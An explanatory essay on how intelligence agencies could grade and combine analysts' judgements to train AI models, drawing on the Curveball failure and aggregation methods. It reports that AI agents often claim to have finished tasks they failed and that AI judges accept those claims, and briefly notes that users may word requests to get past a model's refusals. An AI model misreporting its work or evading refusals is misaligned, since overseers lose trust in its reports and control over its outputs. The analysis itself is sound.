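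In December 2002 a CIA operations manager and a weapons analyst argued at a meeting about the source known as Curveball. The manager said that nobody had vetted him and that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and questioned whether the manager knew them well enough to judge. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case. By the manager's account she had explained her reasons in full, so secrecy can't explain why she lost. An agency that settles disputes between labellers by deferring to whoever has read the most reports could make the same mistake.

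Some of the other errors came from ordinary carelessness. Army specialists said that the tolerances of Iraq's aluminium tubes were too fine for rockets, without knowing the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket in question or of comparable American ones. Analysts also saw signs of growing activity at Iraqi weapons depots, partly because they didn't realise how much satellite coverage had increased.

The commission's main explanation is that nearly everyone assumed Iraq had the weapons. It contrasts this with the attacks of September 2001, when different agencies held different pieces of information. It concludes that the problem on Iraq was that most analysts thought the same thing, not that they were unaware of their colleagues' views. Opening the compartments would have exposed the reliance on one man, but it might not have changed many minds.

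The inquiry's report is the best public account of the failure, but it lacks testimony from the people who knew the source best. The commission's members saw all the US documents they asked for but interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005). The handlers told the newspaper that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they couldn't verify it. CIA analysts had trusted him because he seemed so detailed. The handlers had an obvious reason to distance themselves by then, and the commission found that their service had officially stood by his reporting before the war.

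### One model for everyone, or one for each compartment

An agency that trains a model on secret material must decide which compartments' material to combine. Each document on a network can have a list of permitted readers, but a model has no such list. Training on any document adjusts the same numbers, and every user's answers depend on them. The agency can train the model to refuse certain questions, but a persistent user may find a wording that gets past the refusal.

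Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this a Catch-22, because a model can't do its job without learning too much (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most*). Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, describes an Iraq specialist asking an AI assistant for the real names of all the agency's sources in some part of Asia. Raymond sells software that agencies use to avoid this problem, so he gains if they worry about it. The article identifies no such interest for Harding, and the danger is easy to see without relying on either of them.

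A model can reveal a secret that none of its training documents contained. Suppose the members of one compartment know that a foreign president is dying, so they mark down every draft that assumes he will run for re-election. The reward model receives only the drafts and the marks, but it learns to give such drafts low scores. The tuned model's answers to all users then start to state that he probably won't run. If the company's public model gives a different answer, a user outside the compartment could guess that the agency has secret information about him. Removing secret passages from the training text wouldn't prevent this, because the model learns from marks that reflect the secret.

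The problem would arise in practice under the Pentagon plan reported in March 2026, which would build material such as surveillance reports into a language model. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder. The reported safeguards control what the companies can learn, but they don't separate one military user from another. Aalok Mehta, who had led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised that risk in Engadget.

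Training a separate model for each compartment would prevent such leaks but leave each model with few labels. If an agency can afford 10,000 grades and divides them equally among 20 compartments, each model gets 500. If seven graders judge each answer, 500 grades cover only 71 answers. The Pentagon also wants several suppliers, and Vincent reports that users of its Maven system have already compared models from OpenAI and xAI. Using three suppliers' models in 20 compartments would mean tuning and testing 60 versions, though the three models in each compartment could use the same labels.

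A compromise is to train a common model only in skills that don't depend on secrets. Analysts can use reports on public events to teach it to state likelihood and confidence separately, or to distinguish evidence from assumptions. The compartments' own documents would then stay out of training.

### Looking documents up instead of learning them

Retrieval makes this compromise practical. Software converts an agency's files into a library that can be searched by meaning as well as by keyword. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the libraries she is allowed to use. It gives the relevant passages to a commercial model on a secure server, and the model writes an answer from them. Many such systems then delete the question and the answer. In German's example, an Iraq analyst can get a classified count of US warships in the Persian Gulf but nothing secret about China, because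 her library contains no secret documents about China and the model never trained on any.

Most of the people who recommend these systems in the article sell them or used to. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares the files. Jason Loepatecki's company, Arize, tests the finished systems, and he says he wouldn't deploy AI without his products or a competitor's. Nicolas Chaillan founded Ask Sage, which provides the interface analysts type into, and left in February 2026, a few months after another company bought it for $250 million. They are probably right that retrieval is safer than training on secrets, but none of them gives a measured rate of how often retrieval fails.

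Retrieval gives a model the right documents but doesn't teach it how to weigh them, so analysts still have to grade its answers. Each answer contains material from the compartment, so only analysts with access to the compartment can grade it. Deleting the answer after each session protects the secret, but it also prevents a second grader from checking the label. An agency that wants to check its labels therefore has to keep a copy of each answer inside the compartment.

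Retrieval also relies on each document being marked correctly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an Air Force notice that describes high error rates and frequent over-classification under the present system. If a document's marking is too low, retrieval will show it to people who shouldn't see it. If the marking is too high, the model will answer without the document, and a grader who also hasn't seen it won't know that anything is missing.

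Retrieval also doesn't stop one source from looking like several. A search for mobile weapons plants in 2002 would have returned a long list of reports, nearly all from Curveball, and a model could easily have described them as strong confirmation. If every report from the same person carried the same code number, the software could count sources without naming them. The WMD Commission noted in 2005 that the intelligence agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources a finished report relied on. A code would have shown that the port official in the earlier example was a single source only if the allied service had agreed to use the same one.

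### Ways to check a label without exposing the secret

Intelligence agencies already review their reports in several ways. No agency has publicly described using any of these methods on AI training labels, so applying them to labels is only a proposal.

| Method | Existing practice on reports | Main weakness for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader with the same access | ODNI has two evaluators grade each sampled report | Few people qualify, and they may share assumptions |
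| Check by the agency that runs the source | Required for national estimates since the Iraq failure | Takes up the time of the people who run sources |
| Blind regrading of a sample | No public example | Colleagues may recognise each other's work |
| Sanitised version for outside graders | Agencies publish unclassified versions of some estimates | Removing details can change the right grade |
| Record of what each labeller could see | Partial: after Iraq, the CIA's director began work on linking reports to later warnings | The record is itself a secret |
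| Ombudsman | The CIA has one for political pressure on analysis | Depends on people coming forward |

A second reader's objection may be secret. An undated blog post at Canisius University considers having a Top Secret model check the answers of a model on a Secret network. If the checker replies that an answer contains Top Secret information, the reply reveals this to the lower system, which then becomes Top Secret too. The post is a weak source, but the same problem arises when people do the checking. A reader can't explain a correction to a labeller who isn't cleared for the information behind it. The second reader should therefore come from the same compartment as the labeller but, if possible, from a different office, to reduce the chance that they share the same assumptions.

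An auditor with access to sources' identities could check whether two reports come from the same person and tell the labeller only the answer. In the port example, this would catch the mistake if the allied service cooperated, without revealing the source's name to the labeller.

In blind regrading, another analyst regrades a random sample of items without seeing the original grades. The sample can be small. If 10% of a labeller's grades are clearly wrong, 30 randomly chosen items have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^30). Regrading would detect carelessness and eccentric standards, but it wouldn't have shown that Curveball's reports were false, because most of the analysts who could have regraded them believed him.

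Sanitising items would let many more people grade them. An editor might replace the country, the base and the source with invented ones and keep the structure of the argument. But editing can alter the qualities that graders are judging. When officials reconciled the 2002 estimate with an unclassified paper on the same subject, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the key judgements, which then sounded more certain than they should have. An agency could test its editing by having cleared analysts grade some items in both forms. If the two sets of grades matched on clarity but not on the description of sources, outsiders could grade clarity and leave the description of sources to cleared analysts.

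A record of which documents and source codes each labeller saw would be most useful after a source was discredited. When Defense HUMINT declared Curveball's supporting source a fabricator, it issued a notice but didn't recall his report, so analysts had to remember the notice when they came across the report again. His story reappeared in finished intelligence two months later. With a record of what labellers saw, an agency could find every label that relied on a discredited source, remove those labels and retrain the model. A spy could also use the record to learn who had access to what, so it would have to stay inside the compartment or with a very small audit office.

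An ombudsman hears complaints that an analyst can't safely make to a manager. In November 2003 the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation held confidential interviews about the slow reassessment of Iraq's weapons and found that political pressure had changed nobody's judgement. The commission agreed, but it also found that the CIA's weapons centre had actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors. In a 2004 survey, 23% of analysts in the CIA's analytic directorate said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The commission also reported that two analysts lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). An ombudsman for labels would therefore need to cover ordinary pressure to agree as well as political pressure, and to protect the people who complained.

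### How strict should the compartments be?

The strongest reason for strict compartments is that people can die if a source is exposed. Before Powell's speech, a CIA message warned that if Curveball were exposed, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. Curveball lied in his reports, but an honest source's family would have faced the same danger. Allies also share less when they fear leaks, so opening compartments to more graders could reduce the amount of intelligence the agency has to grade.

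A collection of labels is an especially attractive target because it would show which questions an agency asks and which answers it believes. It also brings together pieces of declassified information, which an adversary can combine to infer secrets, as Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and ODNI in November 2026. Classified systems were reportedly unaffected, which supports keeping the networks separate. The breach should also make an agency cautious about moving sanitised labels to a less protected network.

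Keeping graders separate can also improve the labels, because graders who haven't read one another's work are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. If they see one another's conclusions but not the sources, they lose that independence and still can't check the evidence. The allied intelligence services shared conclusions in this way over Iraq.

However, much of the secrecy protects very little. Wallin thinks the vast majority of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistaken classification to be worrying. The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in October 2026 that incorrect classifications trap vital data in "stovepipes", and ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classifications. The trial could make more material available to graders, though Wallin warns that software might misclassify documents faster than people do.

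Readers from other agencies can also notice what the main office misses. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force all dissented from parts of the 2002 estimate, and the commission judged that their positions were at least somewhat closer to the truth. Their analysts held clearances, so it seems reasonable to have such readers check labels wherever the secret is a report's contents rather than a source's identity.

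Review from outside government is harder to arrange. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) finds that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and that British law exempts them from many of the rules that bind other public bodies. It concludes that they operate with few guardrails or consequences. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance. It had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so many of its findings describe what agencies "appear" or are "likely" to do. The report is mainly about people's rights rather than the accuracy of labels. If it is right about the exemptions, though, an agency that never measured the quality of its labels would face few consequences from outside.

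An agency could allow outside oversight without opening its compartments to the public. It could publish how many of its labels had a second reader with full access, how often the two readers agreed, and how many labels it had withdrawn because a source proved false. Inspectors with clearances could verify these figures. They would also need to choose some labels themselves and trace each one back to its source, because analysts can agree about a source who is lying, as the CIA's weapons analysts would have about Curveball.

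## How should conflicting judgements be combined?

Three analysts put the chance that a naval base will reopen within six months at 70%, 75% and 80%, and their agency needs a single number to train its model on. If all three relied on the same report from the same port official, the sensible number is about 75%. If each had separate evidence, it could be 97%. To choose between these numbers, the agency needs to know where the analysts got their information, and an agency that divides its secrets into compartments may not know.

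### Averaging the evidence or adding it up

The natural logarithm of an event's odds, or log-odds, is convenient for combining estimates because separate pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Analyst B | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Analyst C | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Average of the log-odds | 75% | 3.04 | 1.11 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 97% | 28 | 3.33 |

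Averaging treats the three estimates as different readings of the same evidence. Adding treats them as separate pieces of evidence that happen to point the same way. It also assumes that each analyst would have said 50% without that evidence. The general rule allows for any starting point, or prior:

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ (analyst's log-odds − prior log-odds)

Suppose the government had already announced the reopening, so that everyone started at 80%. The analyst who still says 80% has learned nothing either way, and the other two have learned something that makes a reopening less likely. The rule then gives 64%, lower than any of the three estimates.

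Analysts' sources often overlap only partly. If A and B both relied on the port official and C relied on a satellite image, an agency could average A and B, add C, and get 91% from an even prior. But if A read the CIA's report from the official and B read the allied service's report from the same official, the agency may not notice the overlap. It would then add all three estimates and get 97%.

The formula that Mandel and Barnes used to make the Canadian forecasts less cautious does the same arithmetic, because it multiplies log-odds by a constant, *a*. If the prior is even and the formula is applied to the average log-odds of three estimates, setting *a* to 1 leaves the average unchanged and setting it to 3 gives the sum of the three log-odds. The right value depends on how much the analysts' sources overlap, which is another reason not to use a value from a different group of analysts.

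When the overlap is unknown, averaging is the safer default. Under the logarithmic score that Turtel and colleagues used to train their forecasting model, answering 97% when the true chance is 75% lowers the expected score by 0.34 per question, compared with 0.19 for answering 75% when the true chance is 97%. An agency could also ask analysts to list their sources and say how far each one moved their estimate, so that it can count every source only once. This takes longer, but it also shows whether a 70% estimate is based on one rumour or fifty reports.

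### What averaging can't remove

Even analysts with different sources share training, colleagues and assumptions, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each analyst's error has variance s², and the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ. The average of K analysts then has an error variance of:

(1/K²) × [K × s² + K(K − 1) × ρ × s²] = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

More analysts shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first alone, so the variance never falls below ρ × s². In this example, one analyst's typical error is 20 percentage points:

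| Number of analysts | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11.0 |

When analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of analysts is worth only slightly more than three independent ones. Finding analysts who make different mistakes would be cheaper than adding more. Three analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reach 12.6 points, the same as seven at 0.3. An agency can estimate the correlation between analysts' errors only from questions with known answers, because agreement looks the same whether the analysts are all right or all wrong.

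The formula covers errors that vary from question to question. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, such as the NATO officials' overconfidence. For this reason, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) models bias separately from noise and from the information forecasters have. It also distinguishes general-purpose methods, such as simple averaging and prediction markets, from weighted averages that require records of past performance. Labelling projects usually lack such records. A prediction market like the intelligence community's doesn't need them, but it needs an outcome to determine who gets paid, so it can't settle which of two drafts is better.

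### From majority vote to estimated error rates

For grades and other labels with a few fixed options, the simplest method is a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 15 is right more than 99% of the time. But if one item in ten misleads everyone, the majority can be right at most 90% of the time, however many people vote, even if each labeller is still right 80% of the time and their other errors are unrelated.

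A vote also gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. If analysts judge whether drafts are sound or flawed, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each draft as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each analyst's verdicts with those answers, to estimate how often the analyst passes sound drafts and how often flawed ones.
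3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each draft is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities instead of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimates at some point are:

| Analyst | Passes a sound draft | Passes a flawed draft |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 75% | 55% |

A rejects a draft that B and C pass. The chance of this pattern is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.030 if the draft is sound, and 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.297 if it is flawed. If half of all drafts are sound, the probability that this one is sound is:

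0.030 / (0.030 + 0.297) = 0.09

The method follows A's judgement rather than the majority's because B and C approve so many flawed drafts that their approval is weak evidence that a draft is sound. This correction would be useful if some analysts accept statements more readily than others.

The calculation multiplies the three rates, which assumes that the analysts' errors on drafts of the same quality are unrelated. If B and C both trust a source who is lying, the method counts their agreement as two confirmations and estimates a high error rate for A. It then gives A's verdicts less weight on every other draft. A shared error can therefore do more damage than in a simple vote, where an error on one draft doesn't affect the others.

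Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated a panel with one labeller who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. All three labelled every question in several multiple-choice sets. On a set with four options per question, a model trained on the Dawid-Skene answers scored 19%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, while a model trained on majority verdicts scored 43%. The paper describes the two bad labellers as nearly random, but they were less accurate than random guessing, which makes the test extreme. It still shows that Dawid-Skene gives more weight to the wrong labellers when most of the panel is unreliable.

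### Learning whom to trust during training

REALM is a method that Ghiasvand and colleagues devised to estimate labellers' reliability while it trains the language model. It assumes that a label sometimes reflects the right answer and is sometimes a random guess:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β)/K

P_model is the probability the model gives to that label, K is the number of options, and β is the labeller's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The paper calls β the probability that a label is correct, but that isn't quite what β means in the formula, because with four options a labeller with a β of 0 would still be right a quarter of the time by luck.

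Suppose an analyst grades a draft "poor" on a four-point scale, and the model currently gives that grade a 5% chance. If the analyst's β is 0.9, the formula puts the chance of this label at 0.045 + 0.025 = 0.070. The model's part of that is 0.045/0.070, or 64%, so the label has 64% of the effect it would have in ordinary training. If β is 0.1, the share is 0.005/0.230, or 2%. A surprising label therefore has little effect on the model unless it comes from a reliable analyst.

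Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real labels from crowdworkers, using answers that they treated as correct to score the results. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a model with 250 million parameters:

| Task | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | Several labels: ordinary training | Several labels: majority vote | Several labels: Dawid-Skene | Several labels: REALM |
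|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Classify toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Classify film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Identify emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM did best throughout on the first three tasks. It can also use data with only one label per item, where voting is impossible, so it would suit an agency with few cleared analysts. On toxic comments, training on the majority vote was worse than training on all the labels without combining them.

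The gains would probably be smaller with analysts. For each task, Ghiasvand and colleagues selected the workers who agreed most and least often with the correct answers, which exaggerated the differences between workers. REALM made almost no difference on the emotions task, which used trained raters of similar quality. Analysts who have passed the same courses may be more like those raters than like a mixture of the best and worst crowdworkers.

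REALM also estimates reliability poorly when there are only two options. In one simulation with two-option questions, it gave a labeller who was right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28, though it still ranked that labeller above the others. This makes the most common kind of label, a preference between two drafts, one of the hardest for REALM to assess. Because it needs a fixed list of options, it also can't weigh an analyst's written corrections. The largest model it was tested with had 780 million parameters, far fewer than the models that agencies use.

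### When each analyst labels a single compartment

REALM and Dawid-Skene both compare labellers with one another, directly or through a model that learns from all of them. Compartments can make that comparison impossible. Suppose that Analyst A labels only drafts on a secret naval programme, and Analyst B labels only drafts on tank movements. A's β is 0.9, but the subject is hard, and the model typically gives the right label a 60% chance. B's β is about 0.485, but the subject is easier, and the model gives the right label a 90% chance. With four options, the formula predicts how often each of them gives the right label:

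- A: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1/4 = 0.565
- B: 0.485 × 0.90 + 0.515/4 = 0.565

Here A is careful and B is careless, but their labels fit the model equally well. Because the analyst and the subject always change together, the data can't show how much of the poor fit comes from each. REALM could estimate that A is unreliable and give less weight to the labels on the subject the model most needs to learn. A multi-task version gives each analyst a separate β for each task, but this doesn't help if each analyst does only one task, because that β still mixes the analyst's skill with the subject's difficulty.

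An analyst with better information can also look unreliable. In the earlier example of the dying president, suppose only one of ten labellers knows the secret, and the other nine approve the drafts she marks down. The model can predict the other nine's labels from the text and their habits, but it can't predict hers, so REALM lowers her β, which measures how well her labels fit a pattern the model can learn. Labels based on a secret only one person knows may not fit any such pattern.

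A shared set of unclassified items would make analysts easier to compare. If everyone labelled the same 100 drafts on public events, the agency could see who was careless or unusually lenient, although not who understood the naval programme best. Analysts who belong to two compartments could provide a further link between them. It would also help to have three people in one compartment label some of the same drafts, if the compartment has three suitable people.

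REALM also requires all the labels to be in one place, with a record of which ones came from the same person. Code numbers could replace names, but a spy might still identify analyst 4172 from a list of the subjects they label and when. The agency could run the method separately inside each compartment, but each would then have few labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues leave it to future work to train models across organisations that can't pool their data.

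### Pooling compared with structured techniques

Two experiments have compared ways of improving probability judgements in intelligence analysis. In one, the British experiment with 50 trainee analysts and four fictional tribes, the analysis of competing hypotheses didn't improve accuracy. The researchers also tested ways of improving the analysts' answers afterwards. The correct probabilities for the four tribes were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

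| Answer | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One analyst's original probabilities | 23 |
| One analyst's probabilities, adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| All 50 analysts' adjusted probabilities, averaged | 9 |

Adjusting and averaging together removed 61% of the original error, and groups of two or three gave most of the benefit of averaging. Part of this improvement did not depend on the analysts' knowledge. Random numbers improved by a similar amount when the researchers averaged them, because averages move towards 25% for every tribe, which is already more accurate than a typical analyst's answer. But the analysts' average was better still, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, which the random numbers did not.

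The researchers then tried giving more weight to analysts whose answers were consistent, but this made the average slightly less accurate than weighting everyone equally. They weighted each analyst by e^(−5d), where d is the distance between the analyst's four probabilities and the nearest set that totals 100%. For an analyst who answers 50% for every tribe, the nearest such set is 25% for every tribe. So d is the square root of 4 × 0.25², or 0.5, and the analyst's weight is e^(−2.5), or 0.08, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent analyst.

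That was surprising, because *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* had reported gains of up to 30% over a simple average. Consistency should also help in theory. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* explains that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, there is a consistent set that is more accurate whatever happens. That justifies adjusting a person's answers to make them consistent, but it doesn't prove that consistent people know more.

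In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed data from two earlier studies to find out when the weighting works. The weighting reduced errors by up to 21% on general knowledge questions and up to 38% on problems that people could solve with Bayes' theorem. It worked on general knowledge because people who know the answer are consistent without trying. Someone who is certain that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will also be certain that Buzz Aldrin was not. The method identified these people best when related questions were far apart, because others then couldn't make their answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. In the tribe experiment, by contrast, the four questions came one after another, and everyone had the same information.

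People can also be consistently wrong. In the problems based on Bayes' theorem, four participants answered 50% to every question. Because their answers were perfectly consistent, strong weighting could give them a large share of the influence. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so accuracy got slightly worse beyond a certain group size. Weighting also can't detect a confident mistake, because an analyst who is sure that Curveball is honest can give a perfectly consistent set of probabilities for Iraq's weapons.

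The other experiment, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), compared the analysis of competing hypotheses with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps. Neither technique improved accuracy or helped people deal with related evidence, but adjusting and pooling their answers produced large gains. The participants were playing the role of analysts, so the result is weaker evidence about working analysts.

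According to a summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), people who used the analysis of competing hypotheses tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, a mistake that matters when several reports come from one source. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. Pooled answers were also less accurate after people used the technique than before, and the difference grew with the size of the group. This would be expected if the technique led everyone to the same mistake, because averaging more people's answers reduces their individual errors but not a shared one. The summary doesn't test that explanation, but the result is a reason to measure how a technique affects the pooled answer as well as each person's.

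### Discussing first, then answering again

Formulas can combine analysts' estimates but can't show why they differ. Structured discussion, often called the Delphi method, is meant to do both. Analysts first write down their estimates and reasons. They then read one another's, usually without names, and discuss them. Finally, each analyst makes a new estimate in private, and a coordinator averages the results.

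In the naval base example, a discussion could reveal that A and B had relied on the same port official, or that all three analysts had separate evidence. They could then move towards 91% or 97%, which no average of their first estimates could reach. Answering in private makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. At the CIA's meeting about Curveball, private estimates from everyone in the room would at least have recorded how many people shared the operations manager's doubts.

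IARPA's CREATE programme paid four academic teams to develop software for group analysis. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes one team's system, which combines the Delphi method with Bayesian networks (diagrams of how causes affect one another). Such a diagram can show two reports as branches from one source, so the software doesn't count the source's claim twice. This works only if someone knows that the reports share a source and draws the diagram that way.

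Discussion works only if people can share their reasons, and the rules on compartmented information often forbid that. An analyst who says "I can't tell you why, but I'm at 20%" gives colleagues little to evaluate. Discussion also makes errors more alike, even when it improves each estimate. Adding up the log-odds of estimates made after a discussion would count the same arguments several times, so an agency should average them instead, and keep the private estimates made beforehand to measure how independent its labellers are. If everyone starts with the same false belief, discussion will probably make the group more confident of it.

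### Looking for answers that are surprisingly popular

A minority with better information will lose any vote. The psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find such a minority without asking what it knows. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. The method selects the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. A simple score for each answer is:

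score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose ten analysts judge whether two reports come from independent sources. Seven say yes and predict that 90% of the group will agree. The other three say no because they have learned that the port official talked to both services. They know that few colleagues have heard this, so they predict that 80% will say yes. On average, the ten analysts predict that 87% will say yes and 13% will say no.

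| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 87% | −0.22 |
| No | 30% | 13% | 0.84 |

The method chooses "no", although most analysts said "yes". The method is appealing for compartmented intelligence because the three analysts don't have to reveal their evidence. But if the question is about a secret, the predictions alone may reveal that some people know something the rest don't.

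The method assumes that people who know better also know how unusual their knowledge is. But a false rumour can also be more widely believed than the group predicted. If 20% of analysts wrongly believe that a foreign leader has died, and the group predicted that only 5% would, the method selects the rumour. If everyone makes the same mistake and expects everyone else to make it, the method can't detect it. No public study appears to have tried the method on analysts who label AI output, so an agency would do better to use it to choose which items to recheck than to set the final label.

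### What panels of AI judges show about shared errors

Researchers can repeat experiments on panels of AI models far more cheaply than on panels of analysts. In Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, one model wrote 12 answers to each question, and the task was to pick a correct one. Liu compared a majority vote among the model's own answers with a panel of models from different developers. Each member of the panel solved the problem alone, and Liu chose the answer that most of them reached. The results are in per cent:

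| Test | Vote among the model's own answers | Model scores its own answers | Panel | Best possible choice | Whole panel gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Olympiad problems | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

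A model that answers a question 12 times tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas models from different developers tend to make different ones. On competition maths, the panel found every available correct answer, though the test had only 30 questions. On science, the panel's gain over the model's own vote was not statistically significant.

The last column shows how often all the models give the same wrong answer, an error that comparing their answers cannot reveal. Liu multiplies the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that, when they are, they give the same wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all four are wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, Liu's formula raises this to 19%, but the models may still give different wrong answers. If each model gives the most common wrong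 answer half the time when it errs, all four give it on 0.5⁴ × 19%, or about 1%, of questions. If each does so 90% of the time, this rises to 12%.

This limits how far the result applies to analysts. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so two solvers who reach the same number are probably right. When analysts choose between two drafts, there is only one wrong answer, so any who err will agree with each other. In the example, the figure would be the full 19%. Agreement is therefore better evidence when analysts name a country, a date or a type of missile than when they pick draft A or draft B.

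Many AI models can share the same bias. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites, phones and computers. People had already established the right verdicts for 1,019 attempts. The models all tended to be lenient, and often accepted an agent's claim that it had finished a task when it had failed. On the 284 hardest attempts, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%.

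Voting can't correct a shared bias towards accepting failed attempts, and may strengthen it. If each judge accepts 60% of failed attempts, a majority of three accepts 65% of them and a majority of 15 accepts 79%, even if the judges' errors are otherwise unrelated. Using models from several developers doesn't help if they all lean the same way. Analysts who tend to believe the statements they are given could fail in the same way, and so could a mixed panel of analysts and models.

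This study used a better procedure for its human labels. Three people judged each attempt independently, and their verdict was final unless they disagreed, in which case two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided by discussion rather than by vote. Most of the hard set came from attempts on which people disagreed, so human disagreement was a good guide to where the AI judges would struggle. The process took about 800 hours. An agency could copy it, but should also send the reviewers a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, since all three people can make the same mistake and it would otherwise escape review.

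### Keeping the disagreement

All of these methods reduce several opinions to one, and sometimes the agency should keep them separate. Ten analysts who all say 60% have the same average as six who say 95% and four who say 7.5%. The first group agrees that the evidence is weak, but the second is split between two confident theories, and a policymaker would want to hear both.

With preferences, the easiest way to keep the disagreement is to train on every analyst's choice rather than on the majority vote. If six analysts choose draft A and four choose draft B, a reward model trained on all ten choices learns to score A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the agency first changes all ten choices to A, training keeps widening that gap as though nobody had chosen B.

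A model can also learn to predict each labeller separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which this worked better than training on majority verdicts, and a method called jury learning, which lets the user choose whose judgements should count when the model is in use. An agency could have a draft scored as its strictest graders would score it, or as a panel would if it had equal numbers of people who fear missing an attack and people who fear a false alarm. The agency would then be choosing the panel's composition openly. But this approach requires many labels from each person and a stored model of how each analyst thinks, which would be valuable to an adversary.

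These methods suit disagreements about values, like the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, and questions on which the evidence supports more than one answer. For written reports, an agency can include the dissent in the examples it trains on. An example might state that most analysts expect the base to reopen, that a minority disagrees because the fuel order could be for an exercise, and that the delivery of new cranes would settle the question. This teaches the model more than a 60% label does, because it includes the reason for the doubt. The dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq were closer to the truth than the majority's view, and a vote would have discarded them.

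Recording dissent has drawbacks too. A model trained on many examples that include dissent may learn to add an opposing view to every answer, even when the evidence has settled the question. The strongest reason for a dissent may also be secret information that the report's readers aren't allowed to see.

Keeping the spread of labels is a mistake when somebody can check the answer. If two analysts say that a quotation appears in the cited report and one says it doesn't, the agency should open the report instead of teaching the model that the quotation is 67% likely to be genuine. In the port official example, if eleven analysts grade an answer as though it had two sources and a twelfth discovers that there was only one, the agency should correct the eleven labels. Keeping the spread would teach the model that the error is 92% likely to be right.
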